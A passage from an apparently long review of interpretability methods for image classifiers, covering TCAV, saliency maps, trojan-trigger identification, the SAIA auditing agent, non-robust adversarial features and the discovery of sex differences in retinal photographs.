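TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It also struggled with blur. When the list contained only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores of the spurious and normal networks showed no statistically detectable difference. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but a user could not have detected the planted feature from them. A fixed list of concepts can therefore miss a feature that isn't on it.

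Influence functions also needed a tagged picture to start from. Given one, they ranked more tagged training pictures near the top if the network relied on the tag than if it did not. These pictures came from the class in which the researchers had planted the tag, so a user who checks only whether the top-ranked pictures have the right class could conclude that the network is working properly. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this check can create "illusory confidence".

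They then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each person rated how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had heard beforehand that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned, normal network | Not warned, spurious network | Warned, normal network | Warned, spurious network |
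|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received the warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. The paper concludes that none of the methods worked for people without a warning. In that group, SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, while the normal network stayed at 4. The explanations made people hesitate, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, and an engineer who hesitates still doesn't know to look for a tag.

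*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this work with a score meant to be comparable across all types of explanation. It also assumes that the signal is unknown, but concludes more hopefully that some explanations "may be effective".

### Picking the trigger from a list

Attackers can plant features too. A trojan is a hidden trigger that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears in a picture. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) used trojans to compare saliency tools with feature synthesis tools, which, like feature visualisation, use the network to make new pictures. People then tried to identify the trigger from eight options.

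With even the best of the nine synthesis methods, people chose the right answer less than 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Saliency tools also did poorly on this task, even though they had pictures that contained the trigger. Synthesis methods don't need such pictures, which is an important advantage for the engineer with untagged X-rays. None of them succeeded with "style" trojans, in which the trigger is the style of a picture. Saliency maps had similar trouble with blur.

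Answering a multiple-choice question is also easier than auditing a classifier, because the right answer is already among the options. However, the paper cautions that failing this benchmark may not be strong evidence against a tool, which could be useful for other tasks.

### An agent that tests its own conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, try to remove the need for a list. Their system, SAIA, is an agent, which here means a language model that runs software tools and chooses its next step from the results. It needs only the classifier's scores and never looks at activations. Given a classifier for suits, for example, it works as follows:

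1. SAIA retrieves the ImageNet pictures with the highest "suit" scores and drafts a list of attributes they might share.
2. It writes code to test each attribute. The code can generate new pictures from text or edit existing ones, perhaps by changing the colour of the suit, and then runs the classifier on them.
3. When the tests seem to favour one attribute, SAIA states its conclusion in a sentence.
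4. A separate copy of the language model reads the conclusion and writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. All 20 include a suit, but only the first ten include the attribute. An image generator draws them.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the pictures with their scores and begins another round of tests. It stops after ten rounds at the latest.

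In an example from a poster by Li and colleagues, SAIA first concluded that a suit classifier relied on corporate settings. But some pictures of suits in offices scored low, and some of suits elsewhere scored high. In the next round, SAIA compared men with women and correctly concluded that the classifier relied on the wearer being a man. In the examples shown, the pictures it predicted would score high scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and the others scored between 0.17 and 0.27.

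Most runs finished within two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3. The approach resembles the dermatologists' audit of generated image pairs, with a language model in place of the expert. SAIA's image generator, unlike the one in that audit, is not trained on the classifier. It therefore has no particular tendency to add adversarial patterns, but also none to draw the details that the classifier responds to.

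### 130 classifiers with known answers

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of reliance: on five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella), and the gender or age of the person with it. For gender and age, they also built versions that reverse the usual association, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the person is a man.

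They did not train these reliances into a network. Each classifier consists of an existing object detector, a second network that checks for the attribute, and a rule that combines them. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, let $O(x)$ be the object detector's score for "bird" in picture $x$. The output is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if there is no bird} \\ O(x) & \text{if there is a bird on a beach} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if there is a bird elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

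where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the reliance. The formula comes from Li and colleagues' poster. The paper is confusing on this point. Its main text describes $\alpha$ as the factor that multiplies the score, which would make a large $\alpha$ a weak reliance, but also states that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger one. An appendix equates $\alpha = 1$ with "no discount" and then describes values above 0.5 as a high to extreme discount. With the poster's formula, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach scores 0.4 in a city if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 0.08 if $\alpha$ is 0.9. This agrees with the way the paper reports its results, where 0.9 is the strong setting.

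### How well SAIA did

The main measure is a predictiveness score, the share of pictures for which SAIA's description correctly predicts whether the classifier's score is high or low. A program generates ten pictures that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low, then sorts the classifier's actual scores into high and low. If eight of the first ten and nine of the second ten come out as expected, the predictiveness score is 17/20 = 0.85.

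Colin and colleagues applied the same standard to people when they asked participants to predict how a classifier would separate huskies from wolves. Because their results with heat maps were mixed, they recommended explanations that offer a different kind of information, instead of only refining the maps. A sentence naming an attribute does offer a different kind of information, but in SAIA's tests a language model turned the sentence into pictures, so we don't know how well a person could use it to predict a classifier's decisions.

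Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three other systems. The first follows MILAN and describes the highest-scoring pictures without running experiments. The second follows MAIA, the agent from *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). It runs experiments with the same tools and language model as SAIA, but doesn't check its final conclusion. The third runs ten such agents separately and keeps the description with the highest predictiveness score.

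SAIA's predictiveness score rose over successive rounds and ended higher than those of the three other systems, at both $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. It came close to the score of a correct description written by the researchers. The comparison with the ten separate agents suggests that learning from a failed check helps more than trying again from scratch.

However, in steps 4 and 5, SAIA checks and revises its answer until it does well on nearly the same test as the predictiveness score. A second measure avoids this problem. GPT-4, another language model, compared SAIA's description and a competitor's with the true description of a classifier and chose the one closer in meaning. For the strong reliances, it chose SAIA's description between 59% and 62% of the time, depending on the competitor. If there were no difference between the systems, we would expect 50%. SAIA's descriptions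 are therefore somewhat closer to the truth.

SAIA did worse when $\alpha$ was 0.5. It also did worse with the reversed associations, which Li and colleagues attribute to the assumptions built into its language model. The image generator has similar built-in assumptions, and almost always produced a man when given the prompt "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector relies on the wearer being a man, these pictures all score high and the experiment never varies the wearer's gender.

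The researchers tested this by controlling how often the generator drew a man when asked for "a person", from never to always. SAIA found the tie detector's reliance in every case, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. In another test, the researchers replaced half of SAIA's requests for pictures with blank ones, which produced unrelated images. SAIA recovered in 80% of these cases by changing its approach or leaving the unrelated images out of its analysis.

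### Two attributes at once

A trained classifier can rely on several features together, so Li and colleagues built ten more classifiers with two attributes each. Five needed both attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. For the other five, either attribute was enough. The table shows how many classifiers in each group of five each system got right.

| | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
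|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed, MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either enough, SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either enough, MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly when either attribute was enough because it stopped after finding the first. This can explain only one of its four failures, since it found neither attribute in the other three. A better explanation is that changing one attribute at a time makes each look irrelevant. If a wooden bench stands on a beach, replacing the wood with metal doesn't lower the score because the beach is enough, and moving the wooden bench to a park doesn't lower it because the wood is enough. In the earlier example, removing either the stripes or the mane left the zebra's label unchanged for the same reason. To discover that the classifier relies on these attributes, SAIA would have to remove both and then restore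 them one at a time.

SAIA concluded that this bench classifier preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the description probably predicts some of the scores correctly. But an auditor who trusted the description might waste time collecting pictures of benches without backrests.

### Teachers, classrooms and crosswalks

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and YOLOv8, whose true reliances are unknown. They used CLIP as a classifier by comparing each picture with a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist". SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. YOLOv8 finds objects in pictures, and they tested a version for self-driving cars. SAIA reported that this version relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours cyclists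 seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

There is no planted answer to compare these with, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions also predicted scores for real photographs. The table gives the average score for pictures with the attribute, then for pictures without it.

| Model and object | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
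| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

The difference has the expected direction in all ten comparisons, which Li and colleagues take as strong support. The sizes of the differences are weaker evidence, because for CLIP every gap is smaller in real photographs and the gap for wine glasses almost disappears. A drop from 0.25 to 0.23 might also change many labels or none, depending on how close the next phrase's score is.

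For YOLOv8, the gaps are much larger in real photographs, but crosswalks may not cause the whole difference. The researchers selected these photographs and did not edit them, so someone on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera, better lit, or less hidden by parked cars. The same problem arises with stripes and grass. If crosswalks do cause the whole difference, the model could miss people who cross elsewhere, which would be a serious fault in a car.

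The description also combines viewpoint, pose and setting. On the poster, SAIA concludes that YOLOv8 relies on "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which the paper shortens to crosswalks. Painting out the crosswalk and leaving the pedestrian untouched would show whether the crosswalk matters apart from the pose.

### From planted features to learned ones

SAIA comes closer than TCAV to finding a feature that nobody suspects, but its tests don't quite put it in the position of the engineer with the X-rays. Its instructions state that its task is to reveal biases, and they suggest where to look, including settings, demographic groups, lighting and camera angle. They also give two examples, a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers beaches. Most of the planted reliances involve colour, setting, gender or age. In Adebayo and colleagues'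 experiment, these instructions would count as a warning.

Every classifier in the benchmark also has a planted reliance, so the results can't show how often SAIA would report a reliance that doesn't exist. Such false reports were the main weakness of the saliency maps. SAIA could make them too, because it returns its best conclusion after ten rounds even if none has passed its check. Including some classifiers without a planted reliance, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show how often this happens.

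Planted features also tend to be unusually strong. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks in which the spurious signal changed more than 85% of labels. In SAIA's strong setting, the score of a bird in a city can fall into the benchmark's range for pictures with no bird. An ordinary accuracy test on birds in cities would probably reveal such a fault in a trained classifier. Dependencies that take a special method to find are likely to be weaker, and SAIA was already less successful when missing the attribute halved the score. Li and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. An agent with a current model might do better on these weaker dependencies, but their results don't show whether it would.

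A planted attribute is also easy to describe, because it starts as a description. To build the bird detector that relies on beaches, the researchers typed a phrase about beaches into the network that checks for the attribute. Every classifier in the benchmark therefore has a correct one-sentence answer, and SAIA only has to find it. A feature that a classifier learns in training may not have one.

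## What if the classifier's feature has no name in the domain?

Every method described so far expresses the classifier's features in words that come from an expert, a language model, or someone looking at example images. This works only if the domain has words for whatever the classifier uses. Training gives no reason to expect this, because it rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see or haven't thought to look for.

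### Training on labels that look wrong

The best evidence for patterns that people can't see comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robust if it still does after an adversary has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each picture:

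$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1 and match the label in 90% of pictures. Both have a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If small pixel changes can shift the first feature by at most 0.3, its usefulness stays at 0.5 or above, and the feature is robust. If they can shift the second by 2, its usefulness can fall to −1.2, and the feature then points to the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favors the first feature, because both are equally useful on unaltered pictures.

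To find out whether real photographs contain useful features that aren't robust, Ilyas and colleagues went through these steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat". Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer "cat". The picture still looks like the same dog.
3. Store the picture with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
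4. Train a new classifier on the relabelled pictures only.
5. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that might, for example, assign every dog to "cat" and every cat to "ship". The table shows the accuracy on ordinary photographs. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

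| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, targets chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that had learned what dogs visibly look like would call every ordinary dog a "cat", so visible features should have pushed its accuracy below the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. It reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real cats from perturbations that people can hardly see.

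Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a classifier that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. They also object to techniques, such as SmoothGrad and feature visualisation, that make explanations clearer by imposing assumptions about how they should look, because they think these techniques hide features that matter to the classifier.

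The conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The accuracies show that invisible features can support a fairly good classifier and that ordinary training picks them up, but not how much an ordinary classifier's decision depends on them when visible features are also available and support the same class. Explaining a zebra score by the stripes could still be correct about a large part of the score, and would be wrong only if the explanation were presented as complete.

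### Feature of the data or fault of the network?

The paper drew several published replies, which Ilyas and colleagues discuss in a later version. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" may very slightly strengthen the visible signs of a cat. When the targets are random, nothing else visible predicts the label, so a new classifier could learn from these faint signs. Goh measured the effect and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy. This effect is a less plausible explanation for the results with the fixed rule, because there the dog's much stronger visible features would teach the classifier to call ordinary dogs cats.

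Goh also objects that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. Suppose we add a robust feature, such as stripes, to a number that is unrelated to the class and easy for an adversary to change. The sum correlates with the label because of the stripes, and an adversary can reverse that correlation by changing the number. The sum therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although it contains no invisible information about zebras. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such mixtures can't explain their results. If the features were mixtures, the perturbations would have changed only the fragile number, which predicts nothing in ordinary photographs, so the new classifiers would have failed on such photographs.

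Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial images work differently by building perturbations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others. A classifier trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful about ordinary ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial images that don't directly use features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that both kinds might exist.

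Someone who finds a strange pattern that changes a classifier's output can test the pattern by adding it to pictures from other classes, relabeling them and training a new network on them. If that network does well on ordinary photographs, the pattern carries information about the class. Otherwise, the pattern may be a quirk of the first network, and there may be nothing in the domain to name.

### What would count as success?

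Philosophers disagree about what it means for a network to use a concept, and this affects what a researcher can conclude from finding a name that fits a feature. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The list of human concepts therefore changes over time, and a hundred years ago it didn't include "smartphone".

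According to Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He thinks that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Engineers routinely reuse trained networks for new tasks, which wouldn't work if the networks had learned only quirks of one dataset. TCAV gives evidence that networks learn some human concepts, and adversarial images give evidence that they also learn concepts people don't use. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use outnumber the ones they do. TCAV can't find these non-human concepts because it needs example pictures.

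In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) is more reluctant to credit networks with concepts. Someone who has the concept "dog" can recognise dogs, but also knows that they have legs and may sit when told to. A network may instead contain what he calls a functional concept proxy, which functions like the concept in one set of tasks but fails in others. Adversarial images are part of his evidence. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive who had put on a little make-up, we would doubt that the officer could recognise faces properly, rather than conclude that the officer had an alien concept of faces.

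The two accounts lead to similar experiments but different interpretations of a partial failure. Suppose a component behaves like "stripes" in every wildlife photograph but not in drawings. Freiesleben, who allows that a network can learn a concept to a greater or lesser degree, could say that it has learned this one imperfectly. For Boge, the network would have learned a proxy, and the name "stripes" would hold only for the pictures on which somebody has tested it. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes two relevant senses of "representation". An activation pattern can play a role in the network's processing or stand for something in the world, and evidence for the first doesn't automatically establish the second.

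Boge worries most about proxies for things that people have no concept of. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. In the reverse case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", a network succeeds because it has picked up a real and general pattern, but the researchers can't say what the pattern is. For Boge, success would mean that people acquire concepts that let them match the network's performance and understand the reasons for it, which is more demanding than naming a component.

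One of his examples shows why such patterns are hard to find by inspection. A network called SciNet predicted a pendulum's future position from its past positions, after passing the data through a layer of only three units. One unit's activation followed the damping constant, another's followed the spring constant, and the third unit was barely active. But the researchers found this by plotting the activations against these two constants, which they already knew. If a quantity had been unknown, they wouldn't have known to plot the activations against it.

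Opinions differ on how often people will overcome this difficulty. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* argues that the conditions under which networks give people explanatory understanding are hard to satisfy. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Explainable AI* that explanation methods combined with causal reasoning can let scientists learn from what models have learned.

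### A man's retina or a woman's?

Eye doctors photograph the retina to look for disease. The pictures show blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), and the macula (which provides sharp central vision). Doctors don't learn to tell a patient's sex from these pictures, and they knew of no sign that would let them.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on data from 284,335 patients to predict age, blood pressure, sex and other traits. For sex, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97 in two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. This means the network would give a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's 97% of the time.

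The team also made heat maps, and ophthalmologists looked at those for 100 pictures without knowing which trait each map was for. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. Besides having the usual limits of heat maps, these came from smaller, weaker networks trained for the purpose, so they don't show which parts of a picture the network with an AUC of 0.97 relied on.

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues complained that nobody had yet replicated the result. Others have since come close to doing so. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* reports an AUC of 0.94, with better results for pictures centred on the optic disc and for people aged 65 or younger. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, describes a network by Korot and colleagues with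 an AUC of 0.93. It was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere, so some of what it had learned may have been specific to the Biobank's patients or cameras. The salient region in that network was the fovea, at the centre of the macula, while a network by Munk and colleagues seemed to use the optic disc.

So photographs of the retina contain information about sex, but the heat maps placed it in different locations. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used explanations only as a source of ideas. They trained a network to predict sex, studied visualisations of its behaviour, turned what they noticed into hypotheses about visible differences, and then tested those hypotheses on retinas. An earlier preprint, *Artificial intelligence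 as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), describes this as the first search for clear, visible sex differences in such photographs that drew its hypotheses solely from deep learning and interpretation techniques.

According to the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, the team tested 14 hypotheses. Nine showed a significant difference between men and women, and five of those held up in a further check. Male retinas had more blood vessels and a darker ring around the optic disc. If none of the 14 differences had been real, a 5% significance threshold would have produced fewer than one positive result on average, so chance is unlikely to explain nine. But four of the nine did not hold up, so the list would have been unreliable without the further check.

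The researchers then explained the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without expertise. Both groups identified sex at chance level (50%) before this training and did better after it. Delavari and colleagues report a very large effect size of 2.63 for the ophthalmologists.

This is strong evidence that the differences exist and that people can learn to see them. By Freiesleben's definition, a dark ring as a sign of a male eye is now a human concept. The evidence that the network used the ring is much weaker, because the checks only compared retinas and the training only involved people. Even a misleading heat map can prompt someone to look at the right part of the eye. To test the network, researchers could darken the ring in photographs of women's eyes, change nothing else, and see whether the "male" score rises.

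More recent work on the retina has mostly stopped earlier in this process. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, from 2025, found that heat maps highlighted the macula in women's eyes and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's, and offers this as a hypothesis about where the information lies. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, reviewed programs that search for unusual patterns in retinal images without labels. These programs find signs that doctors already know, especially those with strong contrast and clear outlines, and the review describes finding new signs as a hope for the future. The finding about sex has also been slow to spread. *Evolution of Oculomics*, a 2026 review, still lists sex among the features that "even human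 experts cannot discern", although experts who have had the training now can.

### Known name, new concept, or neither

If a feature can't be named at first, there are three possibilities, and each needs different evidence. The feature may turn out to have a familiar name, specialists may learn to recognise it and add it to their vocabulary, or it may remain describable only in the model's terms, as a direction in a layer or a pattern of pixels.

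| Outcome | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The feature has a known name | A description in existing terms predicts the classifier's output on new pictures, and changing only that property changes the output |
| The domain acquires a new concept | People who couldn't recognise the property learn to do so in new pictures, it holds up in new data, and changing it changes the output |
| The feature can only be described in the model's terms | Changing it changes the output and other networks can learn the class from it, but people still can't recognise it after training |

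The retinal signs meet every condition for a new concept except the last, because nobody has shown that changing them changes the network's output. The perturbations studied by Ilyas and colleagues come closest to a feature that can be described only in the model's terms, but people may be able to partly perceive them. Boge discusses experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people could predict which wrong label a network would give to an adversarial image. He replies that these images were a selected subset on which people and networks happened to agree.

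A failed search for a name is weak evidence that no name is possible. The vessels and the ring were visible in the photographs from which Poplin and colleagues' network recognised sex, though the feature it used might have seemed beyond human perception. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* reports that researchers had compared many measurements of such photographs between men and women. In 2023, Delavari's team showed that specialists could learn to recognise some of the differences.

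Researchers can also measure how much of a network's performance the named features don't explain. Boge describes a particle physics technique called data planing, which Chang and colleagues used on a network trained to detect a hypothetical particle. They weighted the data so that a known quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer distinguished the signal from the background. In one simulation, removing the mass information reduced the network to guessing. In another, the network was reduced to guessing only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles scattered, so the two quantities together accounted for its success.

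The same idea could work for retinas. Suppose the ring is dark in 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. We give each man with a dark ring a weight of 1/80 and each man with a light ring 1/20, and use 1/40 and 1/60 for the women. Dark and light rings then have equal total weight within each sex, so the ring no longer helps to predict sex. If the network still separates men from women in the weighted data, it must be using something else. Repeating this with all the known signs would show whether an unnamed feature remains, but it would not identify that feature.

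### What a forced name hides

If a small perturbation to an image changes a classifier's answer from "dog" to "cat", a program with a fixed vocabulary might attribute the new answer to "pointed ears". But the ears look the same as before, so they can't explain the change.

People also give features names that don't fit. Freiesleben warns that a picture synthesised to activate a unit is ambiguous, and that viewers tend to find familiar concepts in it. If the unit responds to a pattern too fine for them to see, they will probably name something they can see instead.

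In a clinic, such a name could be worse than no name. Suppose a doctor is told that a network recognises sex, or some disease, by a dark ring around the optic disc. She checks the ring and trusts the network whenever the two agree. If the network actually uses another pattern that usually accompanies a dark ring, they will agree most of the time, but her check will tell her little about whether the network is working properly. A new camera could fail to capture the other pattern but still show the ring, and she would have no warning. It would be more useful to tell her how reliably the ring predicts the network's output.

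If people need every feature to have a name, they can try to change the classifier instead of the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the robust features. To replace each original picture, they started from an unrelated one and altered it until its activations matched the original's in the second-last layer of a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. An ordinary classifier trained on the altered pictures did well on ordinary photographs and was much harder to fool. However, robust training can reduce accuracy, because it prevents the classifier from using some features that do predict the label. The robust features may also lack names, since a feature counts as robust if it survives small changes to the pixels, whether or not people have a word for it.
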